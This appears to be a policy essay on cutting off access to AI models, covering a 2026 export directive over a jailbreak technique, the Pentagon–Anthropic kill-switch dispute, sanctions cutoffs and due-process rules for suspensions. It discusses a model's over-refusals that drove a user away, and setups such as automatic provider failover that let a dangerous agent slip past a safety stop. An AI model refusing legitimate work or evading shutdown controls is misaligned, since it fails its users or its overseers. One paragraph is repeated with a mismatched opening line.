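Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes how serious the problem was. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

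Amazon also reported that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is slightly more worrying than that summary suggests. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, on the same task and reported that all eight could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, but she had received the report from Anthropic. The government has published no technical evidence. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on how dangerous the technique was. It is less clear that Anthropic handled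 the warning well. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

Officials also had concerns that a patch would not have resolved. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, and later added about 50 more. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models, so critics suspected retaliation. If a company doesn't know which of these concerns led to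 an order, it can't know what would get the order lifted.

The order's wording did not match the danger Sacks described, because an American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. Transformer concluded that officials wanted the model withdrawn from everyone and used export controls because they were the tool available. Officials had earlier tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, which supports this reading.

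Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order met none of those conditions.

### Whether using a model is an export

Three days after the directive, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that it probably rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. Under these rules, the Commerce Department can send a company an *"is informed" letter* requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

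Bloomberg published the directive on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The directive relied on the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling, and the legal argument is different for each.

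- **The model's weights**, the billions of numbers that make it up. These are plainly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which include some hacking tools. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might count. But this could justify barring all foreigners from the model only if its filters didn't work, which was the very point in dispute.
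- **Any use of the running model.** This matches what the government ordered but has the weakest basis. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

The essay in the Harvard Law Review gives more reason to doubt the third theory. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily count as a "release" of its technology, and that potential access alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code.

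The government's best reply may be the risk of illicit distillation, described earlier. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability to a rival, then access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. It also points out that the directive cited a provision about military intelligence in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners of every nationality.

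Lawyers disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. Rozenshtein called its legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, which was probably quicker, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may find the same. But when a company negotiates instead, no judge examines the government's legal theory, and officials can use it again.

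### From one order to a licensing system

On June 2, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a permit system this way without an existing or new statute to support it.

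OpenAI was the next company to face a request. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and the public release followed. This was a delay rather than a cutoff, since nobody lost a model they were already using. Perez finds that the delay was based on voluntary agreements between the companies and the government.

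The Trump administration denies that it runs a licensing system. In July CNBC reported that officials were dictating which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. ChinaTechNews republished the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. He says a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic has to treat a government request as a condition of release. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework but refused to publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s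 New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, found that it was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

Two companies' experience in one month is a small sample, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway. The best evidence for Conner's view is an administration official's statement to Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, which is in effect a licensing threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had also described the voluntary programme as involuntary preapproval, so the criticism does not come only from the president's opponents.

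When the rules are secret, a business that relies on an agent can't predict when a new model will arrive or whether it will stay available, and can't tell if officials are favouring a competitor. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party's. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but under an unpublished framework the party denied access might never find out.

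### Microsoft's cutoffs under sanctions

Governments could cut people off from cloud services long before they took an interest in AI models. Under sanctions, a government usually names a person or company, prohibits dealings with them and leaves each business to decide what it must stop supplying, rather than sending an order to a particular provider. A cautious provider may stop more than the law requires.

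In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss email service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but did not explain exactly who had disconnected the account or how.

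Both versions of events can be true, since the court could keep its service while its prosecutor lost an account. But it matters who cut off the account. If Microsoft did, an American company directly enforced its government's sanctions against an official of an international court. If the court did so after talking to Microsoft, the sanctions had the same effect, but there was no cutoff by Microsoft for anyone to challenge. European governments took the case as a reason to depend less on American software.

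In the second case, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on July 18, 2025. Within days its staff lost access to their Microsoft email and the messaging service Teams. Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full, and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to suspend the services. On July 28 it asked the Delhi High Court to intervene, and Microsoft restored the services about two days later.

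Microsoft may have feared liability through its European subsidiaries, which must follow EU law. Its quick reversal suggests that it had some choice, although the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the reversal. A customer in Nayara's position can pressure the provider because the provider made the decision. Legion could gain little by suing Anthropic, which would have risked prosecution by restoring the service.

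### Why governments press the provider

| Case | What the government did | Who lost service | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Sent a formal directive to Anthropic | All users | The government lifted the controls after 18 days |
| A telecoms company's access to Mythos, 2026 | Made an informal request to Anthropic | One company | No reported restoration |
| Karim Khan, 2025 | Imposed sanctions on Khan | One official | Khan moved to another service |
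| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Imposed sanctions on the company | One company | Microsoft restored service after about a week |

The telecoms case attracted the least attention, but it may be the easiest kind to repeat. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, some weeks before the June directive, the government asked Anthropic to end a global telecoms company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so. The administration reportedly suspected a South Korean firm of ties to China. News reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The government announced no order or finding that the company could contest.

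A government that wants to stop millions of people from using a model can now send one letter to the company that serves them all, instead of having to find and restrain each person. One person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." The company has other products to protect and needs the government's goodwill for future releases, so it has more to lose from resisting than from disappointing some of its customers.

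The people who lose access have little part in the process. They receive no letter, and they may not know about the order if it is secret. Under Anthropic's business terms, they can't expect compensation. To sue the government, a customer has to show that it caused the loss. Legion therefore stressed in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had only obeyed a command, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports.

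The US Supreme Court considered indirect pressure of this kind in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when insurers in the state were selling policies endorsed by the NRA, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that in 2018 Vullo privately offered to go easy on unrelated violations by Lloyd's, an insurance market, if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also publicly urged banks and insurers to consider the risks of dealing with the NRA, and several insurers stopped doing business with it.

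The justices ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, the NRA had a valid claim under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing or suppressing views the government dislikes. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. The justices also recognised that officials find intermediaries useful because an insurer cares less about the NRA's message than the NRA does, and so is less willing to anger its regulator.

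A newspaper could use the same reasoning if an official pressed an AI provider to cut off the newspaper's research agent because of its articles. The reasoning would be much less useful to a shop whose agent sends invoices, because the shop would struggle to show that anyone was punishing it for its opinions. Legion's users lost a tool, and nobody claimed that the government disliked what they said with it. Anthropic might have had a better claim if it could have proved that the June directive was retaliation for its public position on military AI.

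Proof is another obstacle. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users could not sue federal officials over the removal of their posts because they had not adequately linked the platforms' decisions to official pressure. A user whose account disappears without explanation would have the same difficulty. Even after the NRA's victory, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

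### The case for an emergency power

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that attackers with accounts at three providers are using a jailbroken model to break into power companies. Each provider sees only part of the campaign, and attackers who lose their accounts at one can move to the next. The agency may be unable to explain how it knows without exposing a source. An order to all three providers could end the attackers' access within the hour. Waiting for a court ruling would be far too slow, since even Parler's emergency case took ten days to reach one.

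A provider also has reasons not to shut down a model when it should. It earns money while the model runs, and the victims of an attack are usually not its customers. OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June, even though nobody outside the company was paying for the test. A provider with millions of subscribers would be under more pressure to keep a model running.

Critics of the June directive mostly accept this argument. Transformer holds that private companies should not decide alone what risks society must bear. Days before the directive, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, provided that outside experts assess the risk and the law guards against political favouritism. Perez wants emergency authority to order a halt at the infrastructure level. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review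 and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Bills already before Congress would create such powers.

The events of June are a poor example of such an emergency. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected. Neither side has pointed to an attack that used the jailbreak. The order also cut off people who were using the models to defend software and test its safety.

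A short pause would have been defensible on June 12, when officials had a warning from a credible company and little time to assess it. Anthropic said that same day that other public models could find the same flaws. The government's testers could have checked this claim quickly and learned whether keeping Fable 5 offline protected anyone.

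## How customers protect themselves against a cutoff, and what that does to safety

A customer that fears a cutoff can arrange a second provider, run the model itself or negotiate better terms. Some of these precautions also prevent outsiders from stopping a dangerous agent. The US Department of Defense objected more strongly than any other customer to a provider's off switch, but the evidence in court suggests that the switch it feared did not exist.

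### The Pentagon's fear

From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon found a replacement.

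The Pentagon argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter the model before or during a military operation, as quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, pointed out that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

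### What the evidence showed about the technology

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. According to the declaration, once Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot view the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model and deliver it as a replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before the Pentagon approves it.

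Claude Gov also lacks some of the public version's safety controls. The public version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce its two prohibitions or detect violations by the Pentagon.

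The government did not rebut this evidence. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the Pentagon had its own access to the systems and a strong incentive to find a back door. The lack of a rebuttal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had no remote off switch for Claude Gov.

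The risk from updates is harder to dismiss. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly train a future version to fail or refuse. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, replied that many software suppliers could do something similar, and that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss it. At a hearing in a parallel case in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the real-time kill switch and asked about the model that the Pentagon would need three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. A customer that runs a model on its own network avoids a sudden cutoff but still depends on the provider for the next version.

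### What the judges decided about retaliation

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. In his announcement, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and rhetoric, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as the company became more hostile in the press. Yet the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

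Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that the government should have heard the company before penalising it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington considered a 2018 law with a broader definition. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of its models through training, he wrote, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

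The rulings are compatible on the narrower definition, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of it, but they conflict on retaliation. Neither ruling depends on a finding that Anthropic could switch off a model already in use.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the 2018 law as covering deceptive, subversive acts and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, likewise warns that the ruling could let the government use the law to coerce suppliers. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Both concerns are reasonable. The Pentagon needs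 equipment it can rely on, but a provider that can lose its government business over an openly stated safety restriction has a reason to drop it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

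Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The move took more than six months, even with a presidential order and a large budget.

### Five defences

Most customers have less money and bargaining power than the Pentagon. The table shows whether an agent would keep running under each of five defences.

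| Defence | If one provider bans the customer | If a provider withdraws a model from everyone | If the US government orders all American providers to stop serving the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider with automatic switching | Yes, unless the second also bans the customer | Yes | Only if the second provider is outside the order's reach |
| Purchase through a cloud company | Perhaps, if the cloud company runs the service | No, unless it offers another model | No |
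| Model installed in the customer's network | Yes | Probably, for the installed copy | Perhaps, but without updates or support |
| Contractual continuity terms | Only as long as the contract promises | Only as long as the contract promises | No, unless a court blocks the order |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the law also prohibits its use |

**A second provider** is the most practical choice for many businesses. The agent program sends its requests to another model whenever the first provider returns an error. The business has to test its agent on both models and keep both accounts in good standing. Suppose it would lose $10,000 a day during a suspension and has a 2 percent chance each year (an invented figure) of a suspension as long as log4j's, which lasted 11 days. Its expected loss is 0.02 × 11 × $10,000, or $2,200 a year. If the backup costs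 $6,000 a year to maintain, it pays for itself only when the daily loss exceeds about $27,000. A business that could not survive one suspension might want a backup anyway.

Both providers keep their own filters and can still ban the customer, but automatic switching can undo a justified cutoff. If the first provider stops an agent that is deleting the wrong files, the program may continue with the second, which doesn't know why the first stopped it. A safer program would switch after an outage but wait for a person after a safety refusal or a suspension. It can do this only if the provider's error message distinguishes outages from refusals and suspensions.

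**Buying through a cloud company** can protect a customer from the model company's account bans if the cloud company runs the service, as AWS does with Bedrock. But AWS can suspend the customer too, and the customer might then lose its databases and website along with its agent. A cloud company also can't keep supplying a model that a government has ordered withdrawn. Some of the safety controls move to the cloud company, which has to detect misuse and decide whom to cut off. The model company may see less of what customers are doing.

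**Installing the model in the customer's own network** prevents the provider from cutting it off remotely. The customer needs suitable hardware, staff to test each new version, and a provider willing to hand over its model. Anthropic's security clearance for classified work alone took 18 months. The provider can also lose its ability to see misuse, block a request or ban a user, as Claude Gov shows. The customer then has to supervise itself, which a ministry or company that intends to misuse the model won't do.

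**Contractual continuity terms** can require the provider to give notice before a cutoff, allow a winding-down period or help the customer move to another provider. A large customer may have to pay more for these terms, and a small one usually can't get them. The terms leave the provider's safety controls intact if they allow an immediate stop in an emergency. A notice period without that exception would also protect a customer who was using the agent to steal data.

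In April 2025, Microsoft promised to contest any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary, and to write that commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also planned for European partners to keep the services running if Microsoft had to suspend them. The promise makes it harder for a government to count on a provider to comply silently. But a lawsuit takes time, and Anthropic's users lost access less than five hours after the June directive arrived.

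The US government has imposed much stronger continuity terms for itself. Constantin describes a presidential memo of June 2026 that requires suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. This would prevent the sudden shutdown that the Pentagon feared, but it could also delay a supplier's fix for a dangerous fault.

**An open-weight model on the customer's own machines** keeps working through almost any cutoff. The customer pays for hardware and engineers, and usually accepts a somewhat weaker model. No provider can monitor the agent, ban its operator or recall a version that turns out to be dangerous. The customer can avoid the hardware costs by renting the same model from a hosting company, but that company can then cut the customer off. A customer could also keep an open-weight model only as a backup, in which case the main provider's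 controls work until it cuts the customer off and the customer switches to the backup.

### What customers have done so far

The cases of Karim Khan and Nayara Energy give European customers good reason to worry about American cutoffs. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* cites a survey by Proton in which 74 percent of respondents were worried about losing access to services. Proton benefits from this worry because it sells alternatives to American services. The survey also doesn't show how many respondents acted on their concern.

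Some institutions have taken steps to protect themselves against a cutoff. In October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. The same month, the European Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million for *sovereign cloud* services (services that limit foreign control) and chose to grade bidders partly on their exposure to foreign law. In January 2026, AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany, which it says can keep running if disconnected from the rest of the world.

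These measures mainly protect data and ordinary software. A company that runs its agent program on a sovereign cloud but sends requests to a model in the United States still loses the model if the American provider cuts off access. AWS's European cloud belongs to an American company, so it is uncertain how well it would withstand an order from American authorities.

The June 2026 withdrawal is a closer example for AI agents. Constantin notes that Indian developers lost the two models overnight, and that the French AI company Mistral has been building models for defence. But there are no public figures on how many customers left American providers because of the withdrawal. Those who switched to another Claude model kept their agents running but depended on Anthropic as much as before.

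American companies are also adopting models that their developers can't switch off, but apparently for reasons other than fear of a cutoff. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

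The chairs consider the models a security risk and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If the recommendation were adopted, a company that had chosen one of these models as insurance against a cutoff could lose the right to use it in work for some customers, even though nobody could switch it off.

### Does distrust weaken the off switch?

Every customer that moves to a model nobody else can stop is beyond the reach of a provider's safety controls. Providers that suspend people carelessly may therefore make shutdown less useful, even if each suspension stops some abuse. A simple formula shows when this matters:

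dangerous agents stopped = N × h × (1 − l) × c

Here *N* is the number of customers, *h* is the share whose agents become dangerous, *l* is the share of customers who have left for models that no provider can stop, and *c* is the share of the remaining dangerous agents that providers stop in time.

Suppose 100 customers have agents that become dangerous, and providers stop half of the agents they can reach. If no customers leave, providers stop 50. If distrust drives away 10 percent of customers, providers stop 45. Suppose providers then adopt fairer procedures, which slow them down so that they stop only 48 percent of the agents they can reach. If only 2 percent of customers now leave, providers stop about 47 agents, so the fairer procedures improve safety. If 8 percent still leave, providers stop about 44, and the procedures make safety slightly worse.

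These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that customers who leave are as likely as the rest to have a dangerous agent, which may not be true. Security testers have more reason than most to leave, because their work sets off false alarms, and their agents can do more damage than an agent that sends invoices.

The threat of a cutoff may not drive most customers away, because the best models are available only from providers. A customer that switches to another provider can also still be cut off by the new one. But quality will keep fewer customers if open-weight models catch up, and it matters less for simple tasks that a cheaper model already does well.

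Another objection is that serious attackers, such as the well-prepared espionage group, would leave however fairly the provider treats its other customers. A better appeals process would probably not change what less capable criminals do either. Distrust therefore does little directly to move deliberate attackers beyond the provider's control. It could help them indirectly if it led honest businesses to pay for improvements to open-weight models that attackers also use, though nobody has measured this effect.

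The argument is stronger for honest customers whose agents malfunction or fall under an attacker's control. These customers would want to stop the agent and could do so on their own machines, but they may not know anything is wrong. By leaving, they lose a provider that might have noticed the problem and warned them. The people their agent harms also lose a company that could have traced the agent and cut it off.

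The Pentagon's case shows that giving up the ability to shut down a model may not be enough to earn a customer's trust. Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, yet the Pentagon still objected to the contract terms and worried about the next version. The case does not show that distrust led a customer to escape its provider's control, because Anthropic already lacked that control.

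Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model in July 2026, after Claude's refusals, is a better example of a safety control causing a legitimate user to leave. The company needed a model that would answer during an emergency, and a promise to review the refusals later would not have helped. The companies in the House chairs' report were attracted by price and flexibility, which fairer suspensions would not change. Fairer treatment is most likely to keep customers who want a provider's best model but can't risk losing it without warning or explanation.

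## Rules proposed for a fair cutoff

A fair procedure has to let a provider stop a dangerous agent at once and still give a wrongly suspended customer a quick way to regain access. Courts have long dealt with the same conflict when governments take away benefits, licences and jobs. Their rulings, and bills now before legislatures in Washington and London, suggest what a provider or a government could owe the people it cuts off.

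### Due process as a balance

*Due process* is the procedure that a government owes people when it takes something from them. The US Supreme Court set out its main test for due process in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits until officials decided, largely from medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. They stopped the payments and offered him a hearing afterwards. The Court weighed the importance of what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which other safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards.

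The Court ruled against Eldridge. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before officials ended someone's welfare payments, because a person on welfare may have nothing else to live on. In Eldridge's case, the justices thought disability benefits were usually less vital and written medical evidence was fairly reliable. Eldridge could also reply in writing before the payments stopped, and he would have received the missed money if he had won the later hearing.

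An AI provider could cite this reasoning to defend stopping an agent first and hearing the customer later. But Eldridge was given a warning with reasons and was entitled to full repayment after a mistake, and AI customers usually lack both safeguards. A business that loses sales during a wrongful suspension can recover almost nothing under the standard terms. The case for a quick and careful review is stronger when the provider will repay less.

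The constitutional guarantee applies to governments, not private companies. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a private non-profit did not become part of the state by running New York's public-access television channels. A provider that suspends a customer on its own initiative therefore owes that customer only what its contract and ordinary legislation require.

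The guarantee does apply when a government orders a cutoff, but it mainly protects the company that receives the order. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials ended a nursing home's public funding, so residents might have to move. The Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing, because the officials had acted against the home and the residents' loss was indirect. Users would face the same argument if they lost a model because of a government order to its provider.

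### Better notices, or better systems?

Danielle Citron, a law professor, studied what happens to due process when software makes decisions. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she described a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules. One of them cut off food stamps to people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Claimants who did not know a rule existed could not contest it.

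Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that officials could give people a real explanation. She also worried that people who review a computer's decisions tend to trust it, so she proposed that hearing officers explain in detail how far they had relied on it. An AI provider could adopt both ideas by recording why its software flagged an account and requiring the reviewer to identify some evidence beyond the flag.

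The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that civil society groups and academics published in 2018 and revised in 2021, apply similar ideas to private platforms. The principles call on companies to publish how many posts and accounts they act against, tell each affected user which rule they broke and how the company detected it, and offer an appeal to a person who did not make the original decision. Users should also be able to read the notice after losing their account. This matters because some users in the November 2026 complaints about OpenAI learned that their accounts had been closed only when they could not log in.

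Evelyn Douek, another law professor, argues that this approach relies too much on individual appeals. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she points out that appeals correct errors one at a time, after the harm, and only for people who appeal. A company can reverse thousands of decisions without finding the faulty setting that caused them. She wants regulators to oversee the system itself by requiring companies to undergo audits, publish their plans and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those with commercial or political interests in the result. That separation would matter at an AI provider that can suspend its competitors.

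A provider could audit a random sample of its bans to estimate what share were wrong, a figure no provider publishes. Suppose Anthropic drew 1,000 cases at random from its 11.4 million bans in early 2026 and spent ten minutes reviewing each, or about 167 hours in total. If 30 of the bans proved wrong, the company could estimate that 2 to 4 percent of the 11.4 million were wrong, or roughly 230,000 to 460,000 accounts. Reviewers would miss some mistakes because they would not hear from the users, but the sample would include people who never appealed.

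Audits cannot replace appeals, because a business with a halted agent still needs its own case decided.

Some newer proposals are specific to AI agents. Blycha and colleagues, for example, propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Revoking an agent's registration, which they call a "legal kill switch", would end its legal authority to act. Organisations that admitted only registered agents would then refuse the agent, even if it had switched to another provider. This would make a justified cutoff harder to evade, but it would also make a mistaken one much worse, because the agent's owner could no longer escape it by changing providers.

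### How sure a provider should be

The balancing test in *Mathews* determines how much procedure to offer. A similar calculation gives a standard of proof, or how likely misuse must be before a provider should act.

Let *p* be the probability of misuse, *L* the loss to a legitimate user from a cutoff, and *H* the harm that the cutoff would prevent. If the provider acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L, because the user may be innocent. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × H. Acting is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which gives:

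act when p > L / (L + H)

Suppose a one-hour pause would cost a legitimate business $500 and could prevent $1 million of harm. The provider should pause the agent if the probability of misuse exceeds 500 / 1,000,500, or 0.05 percent. A ban might cost the same business $50,000. If the pause has already prevented most of the damage and the ban would prevent only a further $100,000, the provider should impose the ban only if the probability of misuse exceeds 33 percent.

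A weak alarm can therefore justify a short pause but not a ban. A longer pause requires a higher probability of harm. At $500 an hour, stopping the agent for three days would cost $36,000, which would be justified only if the probability of the same $1 million of harm were at least about 3.5 percent. A provider that wants to extend a pause should look for more evidence instead of relying on the original alarm.

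The formula uses the harm that a cutoff *prevents*, which can be much smaller than the harm that misuse causes. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, and even strong evidence of a jailbreak would not have justified it. Likewise, a ban prevents less harm when the banned user can switch to an equally good model.

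The rule also doesn't account for who bears the losses. A provider might lose $2,000 in fees from a wrongful ban but expect to lose $50,000 from an intrusion through legal costs and bad publicity. It would then benefit from imposing a ban once the probability of an intrusion reached about 4 percent, far below the 33 percent in the example. Compensating wrongly banned customers would narrow the gap.

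The rule also doesn't account for who bears the losses. A provider that paused agents whenever the probability of an intrusion was 0.05 percent would stop about 2,000 innocent users for each real intrusion. The total cost would equal the harm prevented, about $1 million, so the pauses would be acceptable under the rule even if they affected the same security testers every week. Those testers would have a good claim to a faster review or a credit.

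Very large estimates of harm can make almost any cutoff look justified. If an official claims that a ban costing $50,000 could prevent $1 billion of damage, the required probability of misuse falls to 0.005 percent. A reviewer has to test the estimate of harm as well as the evidence of misuse. The provider also needs a realistic probability for the formula. When misuse is rare, an alarm from even an accurate detector can be much less than 50 percent likely to be right.

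Finally, the formula is for a provider that must decide now, but a provider can often learn more first. Suppose it has paused 100 accounts, of which 60 are malicious, and a ban has the costs and benefits given above. Banning them all would cost the 40 legitimate users $2 million. A review at $200 an account might clear 30 of those users, along with three malicious ones. It would save the legitimate users $1.5 million, allow $300,000 of harm and cost $20,000. The review is therefore worth doing, even though the formula alone would support banning every account.

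### The AI Kill Switch Act

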